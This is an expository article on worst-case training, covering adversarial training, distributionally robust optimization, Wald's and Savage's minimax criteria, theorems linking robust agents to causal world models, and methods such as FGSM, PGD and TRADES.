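# Adversarial training and distributionally robust optimization as approximations to worst-case hypotheses

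## From average loss to worst-case loss

Ordinary training minimizes a machine-learning model's average loss, while adversarial training, distributionally robust optimization (DRO) and adversarial environment design train a model against the worst case in a chosen set. Adversarial training alters individual inputs, such as photographs, to raise the model's error. DRO works on whole probability distributions, and environment design works on the mazes, tracks or games in which a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and reward) practises. These methods are usually used to make models reliable. They are also of theoretical interest because some theorems conclude that an agent that does well under every change in a large set must contain a model of its world, and a good average alone does not satisfy the premise of those theorems.

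### Average risk and rare cases

A loss function gives each output of a model a number, higher for worse outputs. The simplest one for a classifier is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the model has adjustable parameters $\theta$ and the data, pairs of an input $x$ and a correct answer $y$, come from a distribution $P$, then the average risk is the expected loss over that distribution, and ordinary training looks for

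$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(\theta; x, y)\,].$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so in practice the average is taken over a finite sample. The same kind of objective appears in operations research as the "stochastic program", which Beale and Dantzig introduced independently in 1955. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, identify stochastic programs as the theoretical basis of this way of training.

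Average risk refers to only one distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the training data and that of the data the model encounters in use. Such shifts can be ordinary. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), who adapt language models to small collections of text in *Small Data, Big Noise*, are concerned about typing errors, dialect, and the move from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews. Low average risk on Yelp reviews does not guarantee low average risk on Amazon reviews.

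For agents, regret is often a more useful quantity than loss. The regret of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) in an environment is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for that environment. If the best policy for a maze gets a reward of 0.8 and the agent gets 0.5, the agent's regret is 0.3. Regret cannot be negative, which makes the following calculation possible.

Suppose that an agent's regret, averaged over everything it encounters, is at most $e$, and that one particular case comes up with probability $p$. That case adds $p$ times the regret there to the average. Good results elsewhere cannot cancel the contribution, because no other term is below zero. Hence

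$$p \cdot \text{regret in the case} \le e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{regret in the case} \le \frac{e}{p}.$$

If $e$ = 0.01 and regret ranges from 0 to 1, the agent's regret is at most 0.1 in a case of probability 0.1. In a case of probability 0.001, the bound is 10, which rules out nothing because regret cannot exceed 1. The same is true of every case with a probability of 0.01 or less. A tighter argument would not help, because an agent that fails completely in ten separate cases of probability 0.001 and performs perfectly everywhere else has an average regret of exactly 0.01.

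Lowering the average regret would limit the regret in rare cases, but to guarantee a regret of at most 0.1 in the case of probability 0.001, the average would have to fall a hundredfold, to 0.0001. The data may not permit this, because a random sample of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance of containing no instance of that case, and then the training loss does not depend on how the agent handles it. Suppose the agent fails completely in that case and has no regret elsewhere. If the distribution shifts so that the case makes up half of what the agent encounters, average regret rises from 0.001 to 0.5, even though the agent has not changed.

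A bound on the largest regret also bounds the average regret, whatever the probabilities of the cases are or later become. For example, if regret is at most 0.01 in every case, then the average is at most 0.01 too.

### The min-max objective

Worst-case training replaces the single distribution with a set $U$ of possibilities. Write $R(\theta; u)$ for the model's expected loss when the possibility $u$ holds. The objective is then

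$$\min_\theta \; \max_{u \in U} \; R(\theta; u).$$

The min-max objective has three parts. $U$ is the uncertainty set, whose members may be altered inputs, probability distributions or environments. The inner maximization searches $U$ for the member that gives the current model the highest expected loss, which is the worst-case risk. The outer minimization changes the model's parameters to lower that risk. Training alternates between the maximization and the minimization because improving the model against one member of the set usually leaves another as the worst.

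In adversarial training the maximum moves inside the average, because each example has an uncertainty set of its own. Cohen and colleagues write the objective in this form, with $S_x$ for the set around the input $x$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x' \in S_x} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Big].$$

The set $S_x$ can be a ball, meaning all points within a small distance of $x$, or a finite list, such as the versions of a sentence with a few characters changed. The examples still come from $P$, so this objective takes the worst case around each example and then averages across examples.

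If $U$ contains only the training distribution, the min-max objective reduces to the average-loss objective. Adding distributions to $U$ can raise but never lower a given model's worst-case risk, so a worst-case risk figure can't be interpreted without knowing $U$.

### Wald's rule and Savage's objection

The worst-case criterion is older than machine learning. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated statistics as the choice of a rule that turns data into decisions when the true distribution is known only to belong to a given class. In one of his examples, an inspector must accept or reject a lot of manufactured goods with an unknown share of defective units after examining a small sample. Each rule has a risk, which Wald defined as its expected loss plus the expected cost of sampling, and this risk depends on the true share of defectives. An inspector who knows how often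 each share occurs can choose the rule with the lowest average risk. For an inspector without that knowledge, Wald considered the minimax solution, the rule with the smallest maximum risk, to be in general a reasonable choice.

Wald interpreted the problem as a two-person game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Kuhn and colleagues still use this language when they call the inner maximization "nature's subproblem". Wald also proved that, under fairly general conditions, a minimax rule is the best rule on average for one particular distribution over the possible states of the world, which he called the least favorable. Under those conditions, preparing for the worst case is equivalent to minimizing average loss with more weight on the hard cases.

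Leonard Savage, a statistician who discussed the theory with Wald, thought that the rule as Wald wrote it could not be right. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes a 1951 article in which Savage called the criterion "ultrapessimistic". An example from Savage (1972), *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, shows the reason most clearly. A person about to climb a ladder suspects that it may be defective. Buying a new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one brings a gain of 1 unit if it is sound and an injury equivalent to a loss of 10 units if it is not. The table gives Savage's payoffs and, for illustration, adds a third option of following the verdict of a free test that is right 95% of the time.

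| Action | Payoff if defective | Payoff if sound | Worst payoff | Regret if defective | Regret if sound | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a new ladder | −1 | −1 | **−1** | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Use the old ladder | −10 | 1 | −10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Test, then follow the result | −1.45 | 0.90 | −1.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | **0.45** |

Each regret is the best payoff in the column minus the payoff received. The best payoff is −1 for a defective ladder and 1 for a sound one. A person who looks only at the worst payoff buys a new ladder and ignores the test. A more accurate test would not change this choice, because any test that can miss a defective ladder has a worst payoff below −1. Savage found it absurd that no evidence, however relevant, could change the decision. A person who minimizes worst-case regret uses the test, because throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

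Savage's solution was minimax regret, the goal of making the largest regret as small as possible. He gave Wald much of the credit for it and disliked the word "regret", which he thought "charged with emotion". Manski finds the same contrast in medicine, when a planner uses the results of a randomized trial to choose between two treatments. The worst-payoff criterion makes no use of the results, while minimax regret, in common settings with balanced trials, comes close to the obvious policy of picking the treatment with the better average outcome.

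Worst-case loss and worst-case regret agree when the best achievable result is the same in every state, because regret then differs from loss only by a constant. This is roughly true of image classification, if every picture has a clear label and some model could get each of them right. It is not true of an agent's environments, since one maze may allow a high score and another almost none. A maze in which every policy does badly will dominate the worst-case loss, even though its regret stays near zero. This is a good reason to measure classifiers by loss and agents by regret.

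One problem with regret is that it depends on which alternatives are available. Herman Chernoff objected in 1954 that adding an option nobody chooses can change the choice among the others. Savage compared this to a banquet committee that has nearly settled on chicken, learns that goose is also available, and compromises on duck. Manski does not consider the objection fatal, since no other option matches or beats a unique minimax-regret choice in every state. For a trained agent, the practical problem seems more serious to me than the logical one, because calculating regret requires the best achievable result in each environment, which is seldom known.

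### What guarding against the worst case can cost

Even where loss and regret coincide, a worst-case rule can reduce the largest expected loss only slightly while doing much worse in other cases. Savage gives an example that he attributes to Herman Rubin. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and must estimate its chance of heads, with squared error as the loss. The usual estimate is the observed share of heads. The minimax estimate for 100 tosses moves that share one eleventh of the way toward one half. By Savage's formulas, this lowers the largest expected squared error from 0.0025 to about 0.0021. The minimax estimate has that same error for every coin, but the usual estimate is much more accurate for heavily biased coins. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, its error is 0.0009, less than half as much. The minimax estimate has the smaller error only if the true chance of heads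 is between about 0.29 and 0.71. Someone with good reason to think the coin is heavily biased would leave fair coins out of the uncertainty set and get a different rule.

Operations researchers faced the same problem on a larger scale. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015), one of several works that connect the two traditions, lists robust convex optimization among the fields that show Wald's influence. In 1973 Allen Soyster proposed choosing decisions by their worst result over a set of possible parameter values, without using probabilities. According to Kuhn and colleagues, the idea was neglected until the late 1990s, when Aharon Ben-Tal, Arkadi Nemirovski and others developed it into robust optimization. This method treats every value in the set alike, however implausible, which can make the decisions too cautious to be practical. DRO keeps the probabilities and takes the worst case over distributions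 rather than parameter values. Herbert Scarf had already done this in 1958 for a seller who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

### Two questions for every method

Evaluating any method that trains against a worst case therefore requires knowing what is in the uncertainty set and how well the search finds its worst member.

A good worst-case result applies only to the cases in the set. A language model with low worst-case risk over small spelling changes may still fail on a sentence that someone has rewritten from scratch, because the set does not include such rewrites. A larger set covers more cases but risks the excessive caution that troubled Savage and the operations researchers.

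The search matters because the inner maximization is rarely exact. A neural network's loss is a complicated function of its input, so Cohen and colleagues approximate it near each example with a linear function, then step in the direction in which that function increases fastest. Projected gradient descent, the standard search for images, repeats such steps many times. Random sampling is a poor substitute because, in a space of many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of steepest increase. With 10,000 dimensions, a random step typically changes the approximate loss by about a hundredth as much as the best step of equal length, and half the time it lowers it. The loss of the member the search returns is at most the true maximum, so a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is.

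## What theorems about world models assume about an agent's robustness

An agent may achieve low regret over a small uncertainty set while knowing very little about its environment, but low regret over a very large set is hard to achieve without knowing more. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a formal version of this intuition. Worst-case training would have to produce an agent that satisfies the theorem's premise before anyone could rely on its conclusion.

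### Selection theorems

The result is a selection theorem, meaning a theorem about the kind of agent that natural selection, machine-learning training or competition for profit tends to produce in a broad class of environments. The term comes from *Selection Theorems* (2021) by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who writes as johnswentworth. Other examples are the coherence theorems of decision theory, according to which any way of betting that no alternative beats outright is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

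Many selection theorems don't mention selection. They are necessity theorems, which prove that an agent without a certain structure performs worse than it could. The reader has to infer that such agents would die out, which follows only if the selection process measures the performance in question. johnswentworth (2021) guesses in the companion post *What Selection Theorems Do We Expect/Want?* that selection favours agents that still perform well after a small but permanent change in the environment, because every selection process works from a finite and noisy sample. Even if this guess is right, sampling noise explains robustness only to small changes, and Richens and Everitt need robustness to enormous ones.

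Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 proves less than its famous slogan, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and Everitt point out that the proof establishes only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state, a condition that a trivial regulator can satisfy.

### Causal models and local interventions

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The arrows never form a loop. If $\text{pa}_i$ stands for the values of the direct causes of variable $i$, the probability of a complete state of the environment is

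$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{pa}_i).$$

Unlike a table of correlations, the network also predicts what happens when someone intervenes. A low barometer reading and a storm go together because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather. In the network, this intervention replaces the probabilities for the barometer, while every other variable still depends on its own causes as before.

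The theorem uses local interventions, which map the values of one variable to new values regardless of any other variable. Examples are fixing a variable at a constant, moving an object ten centimetres to the left, and swapping true and false. Turning on the heating whenever the room is cold is not local, because it depends on the temperature. Richens and Everitt exclude such interventions because they might create a causal loop. Knowing which ones are safe would require the causal diagram, which Richens and Everitt want to recover.

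They also allow mixtures, which pick one of several interventions at random with given probabilities. For instance, adding noise to a measurement is a mixture of shifts of different sizes.

The resulting uncertainty set is huge. A variable with two values has four local interventions: leave it unchanged, swap the values, fix it at 0 or fix it at 1. Ten such variables allow $4^{10}$ combinations, about a million, before any mixing. Richens and Everitt note that mixtures of these interventions can produce every possible probability distribution over the environment's variables. Unlike the much smaller sets in adversarial training and DRO, which usually keep the shifted environment close to the training data, this set has no such limit.

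### What Richens and Everitt prove

In their setting an agent observes some of the variables and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Write $\Sigma$ for the set of all mixtures of local interventions, $\pi_\sigma$ for the agent's policy after the intervention $\sigma$, and $\pi^*_\sigma$ for the best policy there. The premise is that

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U]-\delta \qquad \text{for every } \sigma\in\Sigma,$$

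so the agent's worst-case regret over $\Sigma$ is at most $\delta$.

Theorem 1 concerns a perfect agent, with $\delta = 0$. An observer who knows the utility function and the list of variables can use the agent's policies alone to work out the causal diagram and all the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the utility. This includes latent variables, which the agent never observes. Theorem 2 extends the result to imperfect agents, for which the observer recovers an approximate model. For small $\delta$, the error in each probability grows in proportion to $\delta$. The recovered diagram contains no false arrows, though it may omit causal effects about as weak as $\delta$.

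Richens and Everitt also prove a converse: anyone with an approximately correct causal model can find policies whose regret grows in proportion to the model's error. Policies with low regret under all these shifts therefore contain the same information as an accurate causal model.

"Carry the same information" is a weaker claim than "contain a world model" in the ordinary sense. A lookup table with the right decision for every intervention would satisfy the premise, and an observer could compute the causal model from it, but no part of the table would resemble a map of causes. Experiments on a trained network's internals can test whether it stores such a map and uses it to decide. Richens and Everitt cite one in which a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello represented the state of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves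 changed to match.

### How a change of decision reveals a probability

The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor must decide whether to give patients a painkiller. The patients may have either of two diseases, X and Y, which nobody can observe directly. Suppose that once X is cured, the drug is worth 4 units to a patient with Y and −1 unit to a patient without it. An observer knows these payoffs and wants to find $p$, the probability that a patient still has Y after a cure for X.

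In a population where everyone has had the cure for X, the drug's expected benefit is $4p-(1-p)=5p-1$. The doctor's decision there reveals only whether $p$ is above 0.2. So the observer turns to mixed populations, in which a share $q$ of the patients has had the cure for X and the rest have had cures for both diseases. The drug costs each of the others 1 unit, and its expected benefit overall is

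$$q(5p-1)-(1-q)=5pq-1.$$

If $p$ is 0.6, this is negative when $q$ is below 1/3 and positive when $q$ is above it, so a perfect doctor switches from withholding the drug to giving it at exactly $q=1/3$. The observer sees where the switch happens and calculates $p=1/(5q)=0.6$.

A doctor who is allowed a regret of up to 0.1 can decide either way for any $q$ between 0.30 and about 0.37. The observer can then tell only that $p$ is between about 0.55 and 0.67. Halving the permitted regret roughly halves this range, in line with Theorem 2.

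To find the arrows, the observer repeats the procedure with X present in every patient. If the probability of Y changes, X is a cause of Y. In larger networks, the observer fixes every variable except one and works backwards from the direct causes of the utility to the causes of those causes. Each probability requires its own series of mixtures, so the theorem needs a large set of shifts.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a two-way decision and two latent variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated imperfect agents that chose at random whenever the worse decision was within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before the shift, the method still found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This suggests that the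 method can tolerate some regret, but these were the smallest environments in which the question arises. The agents were also calculated rather than trained, so the simulation is no evidence that training produces agents with low regret under every shift.

### The other conditions

The theorems assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment variables that determine its utility. Image classification satisfies this assumption, because predicting a label doesn't change the image. Most control and reinforcement-learning tasks violate it. Richens and Everitt expect the theorems to extend to such tasks, since the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

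The best policy must also depend on the probabilities in the environment. If one decision were best in every state, an agent could always make it without knowing anything about the environment. The proof uses this condition to guarantee that the observer can always find a second intervention that makes a different decision best, as the cure for both diseases did above. The theorems still don't cover a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of the payoffs but not their average. If an environment's probabilities and payoffs were drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the chance of getting such a case would be zero.

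Finally, the theorems assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes their conclusion stronger. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also receive the announcement and ignore it, so it needs any knowledge that the informed agent needs. In adversarial training, however, an image classifier receives an altered picture with no description of the alteration, so low regret may be impossible.

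Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts still requires some causal knowledge, though less than the full network, and they leave the details to future work. Their proof suggests that this knowledge would concern the probabilities whose switching points lie inside the smaller set. Theorem 2 does not determine how much knowledge that is for a given training method.

### The smallest possible worst case can be large

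The theorems assume that the agent's largest regret is small, but a method can minimize that regret as far as possible and still leave it too large to satisfy the assumption.

Suppose that two rooms, A and B, look identical to the agent and that each has a left and a right door. In room A the left door pays 1 and the right door pays 0. In room B the payoffs are the other way round. An agent that goes left with probability $q$ has regret $1-q$ in room A and $q$ in room B, so the minimax regret is

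$$\min_q \max(1-q,\,q)=\tfrac12, \qquad \text{reached at } q=\tfrac12.$$

The minimax policy is a coin flip with a regret of 0.5 in both rooms. Swapping the two rooms' payoffs would not change this policy, so an observer could not learn from it which door gives the payoff in each room. More training would not help, because favoring either door lowers the regret in one room and raises it in the other. Minimizing the worst-case loss gives the same policy, because the best achievable payoff is 1 in both rooms. Richens and Everitt note more generally that a completely random policy can satisfy a loose enough regret bound.

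If the agent knows which room it is in, as the theorems assume, the minimax regret drops to 0 and the policy encodes which door gives the reward in each room. If it instead has a sensor that identifies the room correctly 90% of the time, the minimax regret is 0.1, and the agent achieves it by following the sensor.

When some regret is unavoidable, the minimax objective can also fail to penalize regret that is avoidable. Suppose a thousand solvable mazes are added to the two rooms. The rooms keep the largest regret at 0.5 or more, so an agent with a regret of 0.5 in every maze can score as well on the minimax objective as one that solves them all. Applying the theorems therefore requires knowing the regret that training reached in each environment, not just that training converged on a minimax solution.

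### Low average regret on the right tests

Theorems 1 and 2 do not cover agents that act over many steps. Jonathan Richens and colleagues studied such agents in *General Agents Contain World Models* (2025), focusing on goal-conditioned agents, which receive a goal as part of their input. According to Nayebi's *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), they showed that an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy if the agent observes its environment fully and is competent at every goal in a large family. Requiring competence at every goal is again a worst-case premise.

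Nayebi's own theorems don't require a worst-case hypothesis. He proves that low average regret is enough if the average covers diagnostic tests, which are tests an agent cannot do well on without predicting what its environment will do.

A robot's wheels sometimes slip, so the command "forward" moves it to the next square with an unknown probability $p$. In each test, the robot first bets on whether $n$ attempts will produce at most $k$ successes or more than $k$, and then makes the attempts. A robot that can predict its own movements bets on "more than $k$" when $k$ is small and switches to "at most $k$" near $k=np$. The switching point therefore gives an estimate of $p$, as it did in the doctor example. Nayebi's full set of tests contains such bets for every combination of a state, an action and a next state.

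The average suffices because wrong bets cost regret. Suppose the better side of a bet wins with probability $\tfrac12+m$ and the agent chooses the worse side with probability $w$. Nayebi measures regret as a share of the best achievable chance of success, and by that measure it equals

$$w\cdot\frac{4m}{1+2m}.$$

For a bet with a 75% favourite, $m$ is 0.25 and the regret is two thirds of $w$. If regret averages 0.01 over bets at least this lopsided, the agent chooses the wrong side at most 1.5% of the time on average. Choosing the wrong side of a bet near 50–50 adds almost no regret, so regret is weak evidence of how often the agent does so.

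From this Nayebi derives a bound on the average error of the recovered transition probabilities. With 0.25 as the dividing line between lopsided and near-even bets, and $\bar\delta$ for the average regret, the bound is

$$\frac{1.73}{\sqrt{n}}+1.5\,\bar\delta$$

plus a remainder that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. If average regret is 0.01, the two main terms come to about 0.19 for 100 attempts and about 0.03 for 10,000. For a single attempt the bound is useless, and Nayebi notes that an agent with such short-sighted goals doesn't need an accurate model.

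This is consistent with the earlier calculation that a low average leaves rare cases unconstrained. Nayebi's average gives every transition equal weight, however rarely the agent would meet it in use, and his conclusion covers only the average error. An agent with an average regret of 0.01 could still fail completely on 1% of the tests, and these could involve the most dangerous transitions. The recovered model is also less detailed than Richens and Everitt's. It gives the effects of the agent's actions on the next state, but generally does not show which variables within a state cause which others.

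Nayebi extends the argument to agents that see only part of the state and must rely on memory. Suppose an agent's memory is the same after two different histories, but the histories call for opposite bets, each nearly certain to win. Its regret, averaged over the two histories, is then at least about 0.5, the same as for the coin flip. An agent with lower regret must remember something that distinguishes the histories. In the two-room example there was nothing to remember, so no agent could do better.

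The choice of bets also matters more under partial observation. Nayebi constructs two environments with different probabilities in which every simple yes-or-no bet has the same best answer. The answers show only whether a probability is above or below one half. To recover its value, he has the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeats the choice for a range of odds.

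These results require well-chosen tests instead of worst-case robustness. If "yes" is the right answer to 99% of the bets, an agent that always answers "yes" has an average regret of at most 0.01 and needs no model. Nayebi rules this out by requiring a minimum share of clear bets on each side. Ordinary training data are not guaranteed to meet this requirement. If two accounts of the environment recommend the same actions in every situation in the data, low average regret on those data cannot show which account the agent has learned.

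Nayebi's formula for regret also suggests how searching for bad cases might help. Regret on a bet is high only when the agent favours the wrong side and the other side is much more likely to win. An adversary that searches for high regret will therefore tend to find diagnostic tests that the agent fails, provided that the adversary's uncertainty set contains them.

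## Adversarial training: the worst case around each example

Adversarial training gives each training example a small uncertainty set and trains the model on the worst member that a search can find. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which can fail on images with changes invisible to people. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a photograph by the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, then put the picture in a different class. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

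For images, the uncertainty set is usually an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which contains every image whose pixel values all lie within $\varepsilon$ of the original's. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. The limit applies to each value separately, so the adversary may change all 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) of a picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy when the adversary may move each image anywhere within its ball.

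### Many small weights

For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the score of an image $x$ be $w\cdot x+b$, and let its sign decide between two classes with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$. The margin $y(w\cdot x+b)$ is positive when the classifier is right. To lower it as much as possible, the adversary moves every input by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction that counts against the correct label, and the smallest margin in the ball is

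$$y\,(w\cdot x+b)\;-\;\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|.$$

Suppose one weight is 1, a hundred others are 0.05, and $\varepsilon$ is 8/255, or about 0.031. The absolute values of the weights add up to 6, so the margin falls by about 0.19. The large weight accounts for 0.03 of this drop and the hundred small weights for 0.16. If each input instead moved up or down by 0.031 at random, most of the effects would cancel, and the margin would typically change by about 0.035 in either direction.

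Whether the small weights are worth keeping depends on how much their inputs differ between the classes. Suppose each of the hundred inputs averages 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other. Together they add 0.10 to the average margin on clean images, so they are useful in ordinary training. An adversary can subtract 0.16 from the margin through the same weights, so a classifier that will be attacked does better without them. In a linear model, an input raises the average worst-case margin only if its class average is more than $\varepsilon$ from zero.

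Goodfellow and colleagues found how large the combined effect can be when they trained a linear model, logistic regression, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% once each pixel could change by a quarter of the brightness range. Adversarial training of this model needs no search, because the worst-case loss is simply

$$\log\Bigl(1+\exp\bigl(\varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i|w_i| - y(w\cdot x+b)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

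The formula resembles the common loss with an added penalty on the absolute weights, but here the penalty is inside the loss and its effect shrinks as the margin grows. With the weights above, it raises the loss by about 0.10 for an image on the boundary between the classes but by only about 0.001 for an image with a margin of 5.

### One step of training

A neural network is not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

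$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;x,y)\bigr).$$

A network trained on handwritten digits, with equal weight on clean images and FGSM examples, had an error rate of 17.9% on new FGSM examples, against 89.4% for an ordinary network. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate at 86% or more.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the single step with projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step of their method starts with a batch of labelled images. For each image, the program picks a random starting point $x^0$ in the ball and repeats the following move $k$ times:

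$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;x^t,y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any value that has left the ball to the nearest permitted value. The network's weights $\theta$ stay fixed during this search. Afterwards the perturbed images stay fixed, and the program takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, with $B$ for the number of images in the batch and $\eta$ for the learning rate:

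$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta;x_i^k,y_i).$$

The next batch requires a new search, because the weights have changed.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 brightness levels and seven steps of 2 levels each. A pixel that starts 3 levels above its original value and keeps rising moves to 5, 7 and then 9 levels above it, and the projection cuts the 9 back to 8. The seven steps require seven extra gradient calculations per batch, and other researchers have since proposed one-step variants that need less computation. The table gives the accuracy of the larger of two networks on CIFAR-10 test images after each kind of training.

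| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM examples did better on FGSM images than on clean ones, yet it classified no image correctly under PGD. Mądry and colleagues explain that the one-step attack produces a very restricted set of examples, to which the network can overfit. The inner search was too weak for training to produce the robustness that solving the min-max problem would provide.

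### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

The weight update treats the adversarial image as fixed, although new weights may make a different image the worst one. Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, gives conditions under which this does no harm. Let $g(\theta,\delta)$ be the loss with perturbation $\delta$, and let $\varphi(\theta)$ be its maximum over the uncertainty set. If $g$ has a continuous gradient in $\theta$ and the set is closed and bounded, then $\varphi$ changes in a direction $h$ at the rate

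$$\varphi'(\theta;h)=\max_{\delta^*}\; h\cdot\nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*),$$

where $\delta^*$ ranges over all perturbations that tie for the worst. If there is only one, the gradient of the worst-case loss is just the ordinary gradient at that perturbation, and a small enough step against it lowers the worst-case loss.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Most contain units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through, so the loss has kinks where it has no gradient. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training should never land exactly on a kink.

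A more serious problem is that PGD may not find the true maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a case where a point that is not the true maximum yields a zero gradient, so training stops even though the worst-case loss could still fall. Mądry and colleagues argued that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller region, and that the update makes progress against the perturbations in that region. This is a reasonable defence of the method, but it does not cover perturbations in the rest of the ball.

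A different problem arises when several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that the gradient at any one of these perturbations gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) disproved this in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. Cevher (2023) gives a simple counterexample in *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks*. Suppose the loss is $\theta\delta$ with $\delta$ between −1 and 1, so that the worst case is $|\theta|$. At $\theta=0$, every $\delta$ gives the same loss. An update based on $\delta=1$ lowers $\theta$, which raises the worst case above zero.

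In that example no step could have helped, since the worst-case loss was already at its minimum. But a tie can also cause a gradient step to raise the worst-case loss when another step would lower it. Suppose two perturbations of an image, A and B, have equal loss, and that changing two of the network's weights by small amounts $a$ and $b$ changes the loss under A by $2a+b$ and the loss under B by $-2a+b$. A step against A's gradient, with $a=-0.2$ and $b=-0.1$, lowers the loss under A by 0.5 but raises the loss under B, and so the worst-case loss, by 0.3. A step with $a=0$ and $b=-0.1$ lowers both losses by 0.1.

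Latorre and colleagues therefore proposed Danskin's Descent Direction, which uses several adversarial examples for each update. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which restates the problem for text models, describes the method as a search for the best weighted combination of the examples' gradients. On CIFAR-10, the method raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. PGD still gave better results for networks with the usual combination of units and normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why.

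Adversarial training is also not guaranteed to converge. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) studied a linear classifier and an adversary that take turns responding optimally to each other. They proved that this process may never converge, even though the game has exactly one equilibrium in which neither side randomizes, and the classifier is robust at that equilibrium. The case for adversarial training of neural networks is thus mainly experimental. In Mądry and colleagues' runs, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily, and Cevher observes that the lack of a guarantee does not seem to matter in practice.

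### TRADES

Training only on perturbed images gives no separate control over clean accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated the two goals by splitting the errors that a classifier makes under attack. Either the classifier gets the clean image wrong, or it gets the clean image right but the image lies so close to the decision boundary that a permitted perturbation can carry it across. So

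$$\text{robust error}=\text{natural error}+\text{boundary error}.$$

Their example of a conflict between the two terms is a line divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$, with labels that alternate from stripe to stripe. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere has no boundary, so its robust error equals its natural error, which is 50%.

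Zhang and colleagues' training method, TRADES, adds a penalty for predictions that change within the ball. In the version for several classes, with $f_\theta(x)$ for the probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\ell(\theta;x,y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S_x}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\bigr)\Bigr].$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images. The second does not contain the correct label, so the adversary looks for the largest change in the prediction rather than a mistake. In the striped example, the objective favours the classifier that follows the stripes when $\beta$ is very small and the constant classifier when $\beta$ is very large.

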